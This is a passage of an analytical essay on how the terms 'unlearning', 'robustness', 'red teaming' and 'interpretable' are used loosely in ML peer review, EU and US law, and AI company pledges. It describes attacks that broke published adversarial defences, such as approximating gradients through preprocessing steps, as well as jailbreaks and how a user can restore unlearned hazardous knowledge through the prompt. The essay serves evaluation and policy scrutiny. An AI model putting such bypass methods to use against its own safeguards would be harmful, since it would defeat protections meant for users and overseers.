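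Triantafillou and colleagues warn that reviewers "may request the inclusion of inappropriate metrics and baselines", adding to the confusion caused when authors choose unsuitable ones themselves. Triantafillou has helped to design evaluation procedures for unlearning, so the warning is informed, but it isn't a measurement. She and her colleagues cite no particular review and claim only that such requests are possible.

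### A membership test for the wrong claim

The main example is the use of a membership inference attack, an established check for data deletion, to test a method for removing a dangerous behaviour. A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong. A language model has trained on millions of documents, including 1,000 scam emails, and now writes convincing scams. The developer has found 100 of the emails and uses them as the forget set. A tester mixes these with 100 similar emails that the model never saw and measures how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

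| Model | Attack on the 100 known emails | Attack on the other 900 | Writes scams on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Retrained without all 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Unchanged, from a run that memorised no single email | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

Three of the models get a perfect result on the known emails, but two of those three still write scams. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attack on examples outside the forget set could reveal the problem. Such an attack would reveal it in the model retrained without the 100, but not in the unchanged model, which learned the behaviour from the emails as a group without memorising any of them. The tester has to prompt the unchanged model for scams to find out whether it writes them.

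The model that refuses fails the membership test, although it may do everything a safety team wanted. This result counts against the researchers if they claimed behaviour removal in the strict sense, because a model that had never seen the emails would show no trace of them. If they claimed only output suppression, a reviewer who rejected the paper over this result would be holding them to a claim they hadn't made.

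When a claim concerns privacy, a reviewer is right to ask for a membership test, even a tougher one than usual. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes a more rigorous version that still detected supposedly forgotten texts with very high confidence. But tougher tests can also be flawed. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) examines studies that claimed to recover removed knowledge, and finds that some of the tests put substantial new information into the model. A reviewer who asks for one of those tests may get a misleading answer even though the test suits the claim.

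### One set of public reviews

MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, has published the reviews of *Forget-MI* (Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues, 2025), an unlearning paper it accepted that year. *Forget-MI* describes a method for removing a patient's chest X-rays and written reports from a model. It cites the right to be forgotten, so its claim is best read as one of data deletion. Part of the evidence was that the model had become worse at diagnosing the forgotten patients.

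One reviewer, who was very confident and gave the paper 2 out of 6, objected that a worse score on the forget set isn't enough and that the result should be as close as possible to the retrained model's. Hardan and colleagues replied that they had used several measures, including distance from the retrained model, because the field had no consensus on a single standard. That describes the field fairly but doesn't answer the objection. When a patient asks for deletion, the relevant comparison is with a model retrained without that patient's data, however other researchers use the word "unlearning".

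Another reviewer said the baselines were out of date and asked for more advanced ones, including a method that makes a model forget a single visual concept. Hardan and colleagues answered that they wanted to forget patients, not concepts. The concept method appears to belong to a different problem, though someone could perhaps have adapted it to patients. We can't tell from the exchange whether the shared word misled anybody.

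The four reviewers initially gave scores of 2, 3, 4 and 6. After the reply, the most critical one still recommended rejection, this time because the method did poorly on ordinary test patients. Two recommended acceptance, and one of them admitted that the reviewers who wanted to reject the paper "seem to know more about machine unlearning". Two of the three senior reviewers who advised on the decision were in favour. The third was against and called the interpretation of one set of results misleading. The published abstract still lists lower scores on the forgotten patients as an achievement.

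A reviewer noticed the mismatch, and the conference accepted the paper anyway. This doesn't show that the vagueness of "unlearning" got it accepted. The only senior reviewer who explained a vote in favour found the paper well written and timely, and thought its strengths outweighed the concerns and the reply had dealt with them well. A clearer word might not have changed that vote.

### Robustness claims that passed review

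Adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy under small, deliberate changes to an image, has the best-documented record of accepted papers whose claims later failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper proposed a defence and argued, without proof, that it would resist an adversary who knew everything about the classifier except the outcome of any random choices. Athalye and colleagues showed that seven of the defences were weaker than claimed, circumventing six completely and one partly, and posted the results before the conference took place.

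An attack normally searches for damaging changes to a picture by following the *gradient*, which indicates how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error. All seven defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the standard search stalled even though damaging changes still existed. Some defences, for instance, first passed the picture through a cleaning step that broke the gradient. Since the cleaned picture looked much like the original, Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing, and the search worked again. Tested on their own, six of the defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks, and the seventh kept 55%.

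The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, and the new attacks didn't contradict its claims. The team had also run the checks that reveal a stalled search. For example, random changes shouldn't turn up an error that a guided search missed, and allowing larger changes should make the attack succeed more often. A reviewer could have asked the other teams for the same checks, since researchers already knew that hiding the gradient was an incomplete defence.

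Testing then appeared to improve. Almost no defence papers in 2017 used an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed for the particular defence under test, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another leading conference. They chose these partly because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had thought them sound. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen and brought most down to the level of a baseline model. All but one of the original teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

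Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the field. They reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up. They also allowed that some of the techniques might be useful in another form.

### The word or the test?

The defenders had tested their claims of robustness badly, and their reviewers had accepted the tests. The several meanings of "robustness" in use by then can't explain these failures, because critics and defenders agreed on what the claims meant. Both groups of critics attacked each defence under its own threat model, with the same limit on the size of the change and the same assumptions about what the adversary knew.

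Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical", because the tools for a proper test already existed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. In some of those papers, the attack maximised a poor stand-in for the classifier's errors, so even a perfect search could have failed to fool the classifier.

Loose use of the word "adaptive" may have done some harm to peer review, though. Tramèr and colleagues found that papers commonly reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. The word originally described how someone designs an attack, but it was becoming a label for certain existing attacks. A reviewer who checked for an adaptive attack would have found one named in the paper, even if nobody had adapted it to the new defence. The effect on reviewers is an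 inference, since Tramèr and colleagues didn't study the reviews. They suspect a different cause for the reuse, which is that earlier critics had usually published only their final, successful attack and not how they found it.

Vague wording seems more clearly at fault in the case of InstaHide, a privacy method that won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recall a complaint by Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both re-evaluations of robustness. Carlini objected that the InstaHide paper called its algorithm private "without ever saying what that means", so nobody could claim to have broken it.

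*Privacy for Free* won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022 for a method that supposedly trained accurate and private models. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was supposed to prove. The paper's claim was clear enough for critics to test, but the evidence for it was weak. Stricter terminology would have helped with InstaHide, but probably not with this paper or with most of the failed defences.

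### Critiques and corrections

Conferences do publish criticism of loose terminology. NeurIPS accepted *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, the analysis by computer scientists and lawyers, for its 2025 position paper track, and ICML accepted the position paper by Yoon and colleagues in 2026. Reviewers are evidently willing to accept papers arguing that "unlearning" has become too loose a term, but they may not keep that criticism in mind when they judge new unlearning methods.

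*Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*, also at ICML 2026, re-evaluates methods that make an image classifier forget a whole class, such as cars. A classifier retrained without any cars tends to label them as something similar, such as trucks. Using a new membership attack, the paper shows that many unlearning methods pass the usual tests but still leave traces of the deleted class. Because the forget set is the whole class, data deletion and behaviour removal coincide here. The usual tests were too weak to support either claim, and a more exact word would not have made them stronger.

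Schaeffer and colleagues think such corrections depend too much on luck. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Critiques often end up on social media or in smaller publications that few people read. A critique of one well-known paper on adversarial examples has about 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the big conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, and give that paper's authors a role in the review. They prefer "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility" because researchers can draw a misleading conclusion from a perfectly reproducible experiment, which describes most of the problems with stretched terms.

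They concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and they discuss several objections. One is that important critiques already get into the main tracks and sometimes win awards. Another is that a special track could attract petty or hostile submissions. A third is that critics can be wrong, as happened with a 2025 re-evaluation of a robustness defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The critics first announced that the defence wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. The last objection seems to support reviewing critiques carefully more than it counts against publishing them, since critics on social media make the same mistakes and nobody checks their work.

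### A study that would settle the question

Public reviews make it possible to measure how often reviewers and authors misunderstand each other. OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review, can publish a paper together with its reviews, the authors' replies and the decision. Wang, Peng and colleagues collected 5,527 submissions and 16,853 reviews from it for *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), so there is enough material for such a study.

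Two people would read each unlearning paper without seeing its reviews and record whether it claims data deletion, behaviour removal or output suppression. Two others would record which of those claims each test requested by reviewers could support. Comparing the two records would show what share of the requested tests suited a different claim from the one in the paper. It would also show how many accepted papers had evidence only for a weaker claim than the one they made, and how often a reviewer objected. The sample would have to include rejected papers, because reviewers may have turned some down over an unsuitable test.

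*Implicit reporting standards in bibliometric research* (2025) sorted 968 reviewer comments in this way and found that the most common subject was the description of data and methods, at 29.1%. A language model could do a first pass over a larger set. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) has already used GPT-5 to rate the quality of human reviews. People would need to check the model's work, since a model trained on the same literature may make the same mistakes about "unlearning".

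The 2026 ICLR reviews would need separate treatment. During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. According to ICLR's retrospective, the conference then froze the discussion and reset all scores to their values before the authors replied. Researchers therefore can't use those scores to tell whether a reply changed a reviewer's mind.

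Even a high count of mismatches wouldn't prove that the word had caused them, because a careless reviewer may ask for unsuitable tests whatever the method is called. An experiment could isolate the word's effect by randomly assigning each reviewer one of two versions of the same manuscript, identical except that one calls the method "unlearning" and the other calls it "output suppression". The organisers would compare the reviewers' requests and scores. If 25% of reviewers of the "unlearning" version asked for an unsuitable membership test, compared with 10% of reviewers of the other version, about 100 reviewers per version would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

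## What happens when these terms enter laws, standards and company pledges?

Most official texts don't say which technical guarantee they require, and some never use the technical term. A company that has to obey a law usually has only the wording to go on, whereas a peer reviewer who doubts a claim can ask the researchers what they meant. The main examples are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law; the AI Act, adopted by the EU in 2024; and an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023.

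| Text | Official wording | Status in December 2026 | Technical guarantee it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | "erasure of personal data" | Applies | Unsettled for trained models |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Postponed | Stability under accidental disturbance, with no stated size or tolerance |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to tamper | Postponed | Resistance to attack, with no full threat model or success rate |
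| AI Act, Article 13 | users can "interpret a system's output" | Postponed | None of the four technical senses of "interpretable" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Covers high-risk systems only | An explanation, with no test of whether it fits the model |
| Executive order | "structured testing effort to find flaws" | Rescinded | Evidence that particular failures exist |

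### Erasure from a model

Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, for instance because they have withdrawn their consent. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research, and doesn't mention trained models. Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers often read it as covering models as well as training data, and that this reading is still very much in dispute. They think deleting a whole model because one person asked would probably stretch the article too far, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

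Regulators disagree about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that it does not. On this view, a person could demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, so the most anyone could demand of the chatbot itself is output suppression.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and regulators have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anybody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or by asking it questions. Regulators have to consider every means of extraction that somebody is reasonably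 likely to use.

This test matches neither data deletion nor output suppression. A chatbot filter won't satisfy the test if outsiders can access the model's parameters, and the test doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. If a company perfectly removes one customer from a model that has memorised the records of a thousand others, it has achieved data deletion for her, but the model still isn't anonymous. If a model passes, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, so nobody can demand erasure from it. The Opinion prescribes no method of erasure for a model that fails. It mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training, but only as extra safeguards beyond what the law requires, and it groups removal and suppression together.

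Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest technical match to what the EU's Court of Justice required of Google in a 2019 ruling. The case concerned people who asked Google to stop listing certain links under their name. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries and at least "seriously discourage" people there from reaching them another way. It didn't have to remove them worldwide, and Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling didn't necessarily require deletion from the underlying storage. The comparison is limited because a search engine links to pages that other people published, while a chatbot company chooses its own training data.

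### One request, handled two ways

Suppose the former customer from the first section had agreed to let the company train its chatbot on her 40 support conversations. She now withdraws her consent and asks for erasure. The company can quickly delete the conversations from its database, but it also has to decide what to do about the model. It normally has a month to answer her, or up to three if the request is complex.

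For data deletion, the company first has to find every training example about her. The 40 conversations are easy to find because they are filed under her account. A neighbour's complaint that mentions her is harder to find, and someone must decide whether it belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about image generators, asking whether a request covers family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. The company then either retrains the model, probably saving up requests so that one run can handle many, or uses a method that needs less computation and compares the result with a stand-in for the retrained model.

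At the end, the conversations no longer influence the chatbot, but it may still infer things about her from other customers' records. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if she objected to the use of her data without consent and the other customers did consent. Californian regulators are stricter and count an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of somebody.

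For output suppression, the company can add a filter that blocks her name and phone number, perhaps the same afternoon. The filter has to store those details to recognise them, so the company keeps a copy of what she asked it to erase. The filter also affects anybody else with her name, and her conversations still influence the model. The best evidence the company could offer her is a record of attempts to extract her details, including who made them and what access they had.

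A real dispute has followed much the same course. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking answers to prompts containing his name would also block everything else about him.

Article 17 uses the word "erasure" in both cases, but the better remedy depends on why the person asked. The former customer objects to the company's use of her conversations, which a filter does nothing to change. The public figure objected to what ChatGPT told other people, and retraining without the pages that mention him might only have produced a different wrong date.

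### Orders to delete a whole model

American regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to destroy the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from its users. A 2022 order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, included a similar requirement for data that its Kurbo app had collected from children.

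Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. It requires more than data deletion, because the company also loses what the model learned from data it was entitled to use. It is also much easier to check than unlearning, since nobody has to measure how closely one model resembles another. If the company then trains a new model on its lawful data, that model is the reference that unlearning methods try to imitate. Opinion 28/2024 says that European regulators may similarly order a developer to erase part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

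In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) propose targeted unlearning as the remedy for milder harms and destruction of the whole model for serious ones. They advise companies to use exact methods for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday safety, because approximate methods and suppression are often too imprecise to fully satisfy strict laws such as the GDPR. Their proposal seems reasonable, but it would make the wording of orders more important. Unlike an order to destroy a model, which is clear without any technical definition, an order to "unlearn" some data would have to specify what the FTC will compare the model with. Otherwise, the company could reasonably comply by adding a filter.

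### Copyright and dangerous knowledge

Neither guarantee fits copyright law well. In the United States, whether a picture infringes depends partly on whether its expression is "substantially similar" to the original's, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula can decide this. Even after an artist's pictures are removed from the training data, the model may still produce something too similar, as happened with the image generator whose only training images of Mickey Mouse were personal photographs. Removing them may also prevent lawful uses of the pictures, such as parody.

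Either side in a copyright case could also use a retrained model as evidence. A company accused of copying an artist's work might retrain its model without that work, show that the new model still produces a similar picture, and argue that the work therefore wasn't the cause. This argument could be valuable because independent creation is a defence to copyright infringement. Bogen and colleagues call it tempting but incorrect, because other copies of the work, or pictures derived from it, may remain in the training data. The artist's opposite argument, that the picture changed once the work was removed, is somewhat more convincing but also flawed, because even two models trained on identical data can produce noticeably different pictures. Bogen and colleagues don't cite a trial in which either side has made its argument.

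In safety policy, people usually want behaviour removal. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues object that such capabilities have no clear boundary in the training data. A school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want to remove school chemistry from a model. A user can also reintroduce what the developer removed by pasting a recipe into the prompt and asking the model to explain the difficult steps.

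Biden's executive order on AI addressed models that could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model lowers that barrier depends partly on what the user already knows. A drop in the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone who already knows most of the steps.

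### Robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and tools that rank job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It then treats the three separately. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attempts by outsiders to alter how the system behaves, including with poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes.

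The EU AI Act places resistance to inputs designed to make a model err under cybersecurity. Researchers call this resistance "adversarial robustness", and it is the most heavily studied kind of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against performance disruptions. The requirements differ mainly in whether the disruption comes from an accident or from an attacker.

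| Technical use of "robustness" | Most natural place in Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Certified robustness to small changes | Paragraph 5, though the proof also covers accidental changes of that size |
| Accuracy under attack | Paragraph 5 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Paragraph 4 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Paragraph 5 if an outsider does it, unclear if the attacker is an authorised user |

If the team behind the kidney-cancer detector in the section on robustness submitted its results from adversarial attacks under the heading "robustness", the regulator would get useful evidence about paragraph 5 and almost none about paragraph 4. The reverse would be true for the tuberculosis team, which used X-rays from another country.

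The two paragraphs also differ in strength. The adopted paragraph on errors and faults requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while the paragraph on attackers has no such qualification. The Commission's original proposal, which *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, said that systems "shall be resilient" to errors and faults. Neither paragraph gives a number. For general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, Article 55 requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity protection and doesn't mention robustness.

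Researchers who help companies comply have drawn the lines differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists "robustness to attacks" as part of technical robustness, a heading taken from EU ethics guidelines older than the Act. Its check for this is whether somebody has conducted adversarial testing, so a company could pass by holding a red-teaming exercise, whatever the exercise found. The list has separate checks for stress tests and changes in the data, so a company that used all of it would also produce evidence about accidental disturbances. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta et al., 2024) instead counts any input that leads to unintended output as an adversarial attack, even if the user meant no harm. This definition includes accidents that the Act puts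 under paragraph 4.

The Act contains a partial safeguard. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its robustness and cybersecurity and the limitations of both. If the instructions are specific enough, a hospital could learn from them what the developer tested.

None of this binds developers yet. Lawmakers postponed the start of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

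### The standard that should fill in the details

The Act leaves the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to have complied with the Act. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough on robustness. The Commission asked for concrete, verifiable requirements. Its research centre wants a small number of rules that apply across all sectors but are also clear enough to guide particular uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

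One technical report on neural networks defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. It then describes statistical tests, mathematical proofs and expert judgement as ways to assess robustness, but these methods support claims of very different strength.

In 2026, it has been hard to tell which draft standard covers robustness. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness, and said its final working version was about to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists accuracy as Part 4. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the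 German standards body, lists robustness as Part 5, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

The committee appears to have split the draft into narrower parts, which may well make each one clearer. But DIN still lists Part 2, prEN 18229-2, as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency. A developer who cites that number as the robustness standard may be citing a document about something else.

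Cybersecurity guidance is further along than robustness guidance. CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), was open for public comment from May to July 2026. A developer looking for official robustness guidance could easily find this draft first and test only for attacks. The robustness part may still catch up quickly. A related standard on quality management failed to win enough support in January, after drawing 1,288 comments, but had appeared in its final form by July.

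### Red teaming in orders, codes and pledges

Biden's order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition covers searching for failures, not measuring how often they occur. But the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their models' "performance" in red-team tests and what they had done to improve it. Reporting performance does require measuring how often failures occur, and the order left the details to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending both of its reporting requirements.

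The EU went into more detail. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. It lists red teaming among other methods, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Under the code, evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and developers should try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would.

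Under the code, companies also decide in advance which risks they would accept, then judge the model against those criteria before going ahead. This comes closer than any of the other texts to the conditions Feffer and colleagues set for citing red teaming as a reason for release. But each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could both follow the code and release models with quite different failure rates. Tamponi and colleagues add that the code, like the Act, underspecifies robustness.

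The company pledges of late 2026 are much less exact. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first deadline guarantees only that the companies have hired auditors. The value of the audits will depend on those standards.

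Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the pledge sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A company could honour it with very little testing, or perhaps with none if it decided that none was appropriate.

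### Interpreting an output and explaining a decision

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its *deployers*, the organisations that use it, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Interpretability researchers usually want to interpret the model itself, but the law requires only that a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, understand what the result means. A good manual might be enough, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at that result. If a scanner reports "0.7", the manual could explain that about 70% of patients with that score turned out to have the disease, and in which groups of patients the score is less reliable.

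If an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The explanation concerns the decision, which in a credit case may include a loan officer's judgement as well as the model's score. Article 86 is in a later chapter than the postponed duties, and under the Act as adopted it was to apply from August 2026. Since it covers only high-risk systems, lawyers could disagree about how useful it is before December 2027.

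If the bank's loan model is a short points table, the bank can answer such a request by showing the applicant the sum. If the model is a neural network, the bank may run a program that highlights "debt" and "income" and report those as the main elements. Article 86 doesn't require the bank to check whether the program's output depends on the network at all. Two of the picture-explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested failed that check. Without it, the applicant might pay off a debt that played no part in the refusal.

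In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related right in the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused somebody a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula didn't count as one. It suggested that telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. Somebody with access to the system can check such an explanation by changing the data and running the system again. This comes closer to a technical guarantee than Article 86 does, but it still doesn't require an explanation of how the network works internally.

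Sometimes the organisation that must explain a decision can't see inside the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a tool that would use another company's language model to score job applicants. The tool's provider is legally responsible for its compliance, but the model's developer may not share the technical information the provider needs. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool, and an applicant who asks for reasons has even less access to anyone who could know them.

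### Mistakes that happened and mistakes that could

Most of these mismatches are potential problems. No regulator can have accepted attack results as proof of robustness under Article 15, or a poor explanation under Article 13, because developers don't yet have to supply evidence under either article. The court argument based on a retrained model is also hypothetical, and the FTC's orders to destroy models didn't rely on evidence of unlearning.

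The closest thing to a real case is in Italy, where the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. It told OpenAI, among other things, to let people correct false information about themselves or, if that wasn't technically possible, have it erased. In April it announced that OpenAI now let people request erasure and had said correction was impossible for the time being. ChatGPT became available in Italy again. The regulator didn't specify in the announcement whether "erasure" reached the model or only its outputs. It may have knowingly accepted suppression of outputs, which would have dealt with false statements reasonably well. The public record therefore shows that the regulator used the word without stating the guarantee, but not that it relied on the wrong evidence.

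The report for the Seoul summit is a weaker example. It described unlearning as a way to remove dangerous capabilities, although the usual tests show only that the capabilities are suppressed. But it also warned that the methods are often not robust, and Bogen and colleagues don't trace any government decision to the passage. None of these cases shows that a stretched term in a law or pledge has harmed anyone.

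### The case for broad words

Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid technical definitions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, say that the EU deliberately defined "AI system" by what it does, so that the law wouldn't need constant updating as designs changed. They don't say this about "robustness", but the same reasoning applies. If the Act had copied the definition that image researchers used in 2019, which limited the size of each change to an image, it would barely have covered jailbreaks. Lawmakers in effect admitted that good benchmarks and measurement methods didn't exist when they told the Commission, in Article 15, to encourage work on them.

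Requiring exact guarantees can also be too strict. Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators should often accept reasonable best efforts, because perfect removal or suppression may be impossible. A company that removes what it can find and suppresses the rest might then avoid a large fine, even if its model still produces similar material.

This defence depends on somebody supplying the details in time, and work on the robustness part of the standard has barely begun. Many developers of high-risk systems will be able to assess their own compliance, so without a detailed standard they can choose what "robust" means and then certify that their products qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion, together with industry's part in writing the standards, could weaken the rules. Outsiders can't easily follow the drafting either. The Commission told a European Ombudsman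 inquiry that it couldn't share the committee's minutes with the public because of data protection and copyright.

A legal text can be broad about methods and still be exact about the result. The Everalbum order doesn't mention any technique for removing data from a model, and it would apply equally to kinds of model that didn't exist in 2021. It still left little room to argue about what the company had to do, because it identified the models by the data used to build them and required their deletion. Article 17 doesn't define the required result as exactly for a company that wants to keep its model, so the company has to guess which kind of erasure a regulator will accept.

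## Why do terms widen, and should they be narrowed again?

Lawmakers sometimes choose a broad word on purpose, because a law has to outlast the technology it covers. Researchers rarely have that reason, and nobody decided that "unlearning" should include output filters. The word may have widened because new problems looked like the old one, or because the original goal was too hard to test. Researchers and companies may also benefit from a familiar label, and some may want it to be ambiguous.

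The right remedy depends on why the term widened. If researchers lack a name for a new problem, somebody can coin one. If they keep the old name because they lack the resources to run the old test, a new name won't make the test easier to run, but it would stop readers from assuming that somebody had run it.

### New problems and expensive tests

There is decent evidence that new problems helped widen "unlearning". Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the broader use to generative models, whose outputs themselves became a concern. In another clear case, Goel and colleagues applied the word to removing the effects of corrupted pictures when a developer had found only some of them. The computation needed for retraining is unlikely to have been the reason, since their image classifiers were small and they retrained them as part of the study.

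Other researchers do mention cost. Yuan and colleagues cite the expense of retraining as one reason not to treat a retrained model as the standard. Yoon and colleagues don't accept cost as a reason to redefine the goal, but they describe how an easy-to-run test could gradually change what "unlearning" means. Once a benchmark rewards models for failing to answer, methods built to block answers get the best scores, and "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking.

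That mechanism is plausible, but Yoon and colleagues don't measure it over time. Saving compute also can't fully explain Yuan and colleagues' choice of test. They had a reference model for the TOFU benchmark that took little compute to produce, but they judged forgetting by other measures, partly because they disliked the model's invented answers. They seem to have wanted a different result, not just an easier test.

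Dates won't separate the two explanations, because large language models made unwanted outputs more worrying and retraining more expensive at about the same time.

### Rewards and deliberate ambiguity

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, put more weight on what speakers gain. *Polysemy* means that one word has several related senses. Most polysemy is innocent, but they call it *strategic* when people exploit the extra meaning for money, persuasion or status. They trace this practice to the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

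They call this pattern in AI *glosslighting*. A speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the definition if somebody objects. For example, Wei and colleagues studied prompting language models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Their paper leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning", but its title says that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". A company could use "unlearning" the same way, by letting customers take it to mean "deleted" and explaining, if challenged, that researchers also use the word for filters.

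LaCroix and colleagues first describe strategic polysemy as intentional, but later require only that people will foreseeably misread the word and that institutions reward its use. They compare this with a political code word such as "inner city", which people can repeat without knowing what it signals to others. A researcher who means only the technical definition can therefore take part in glosslighting.

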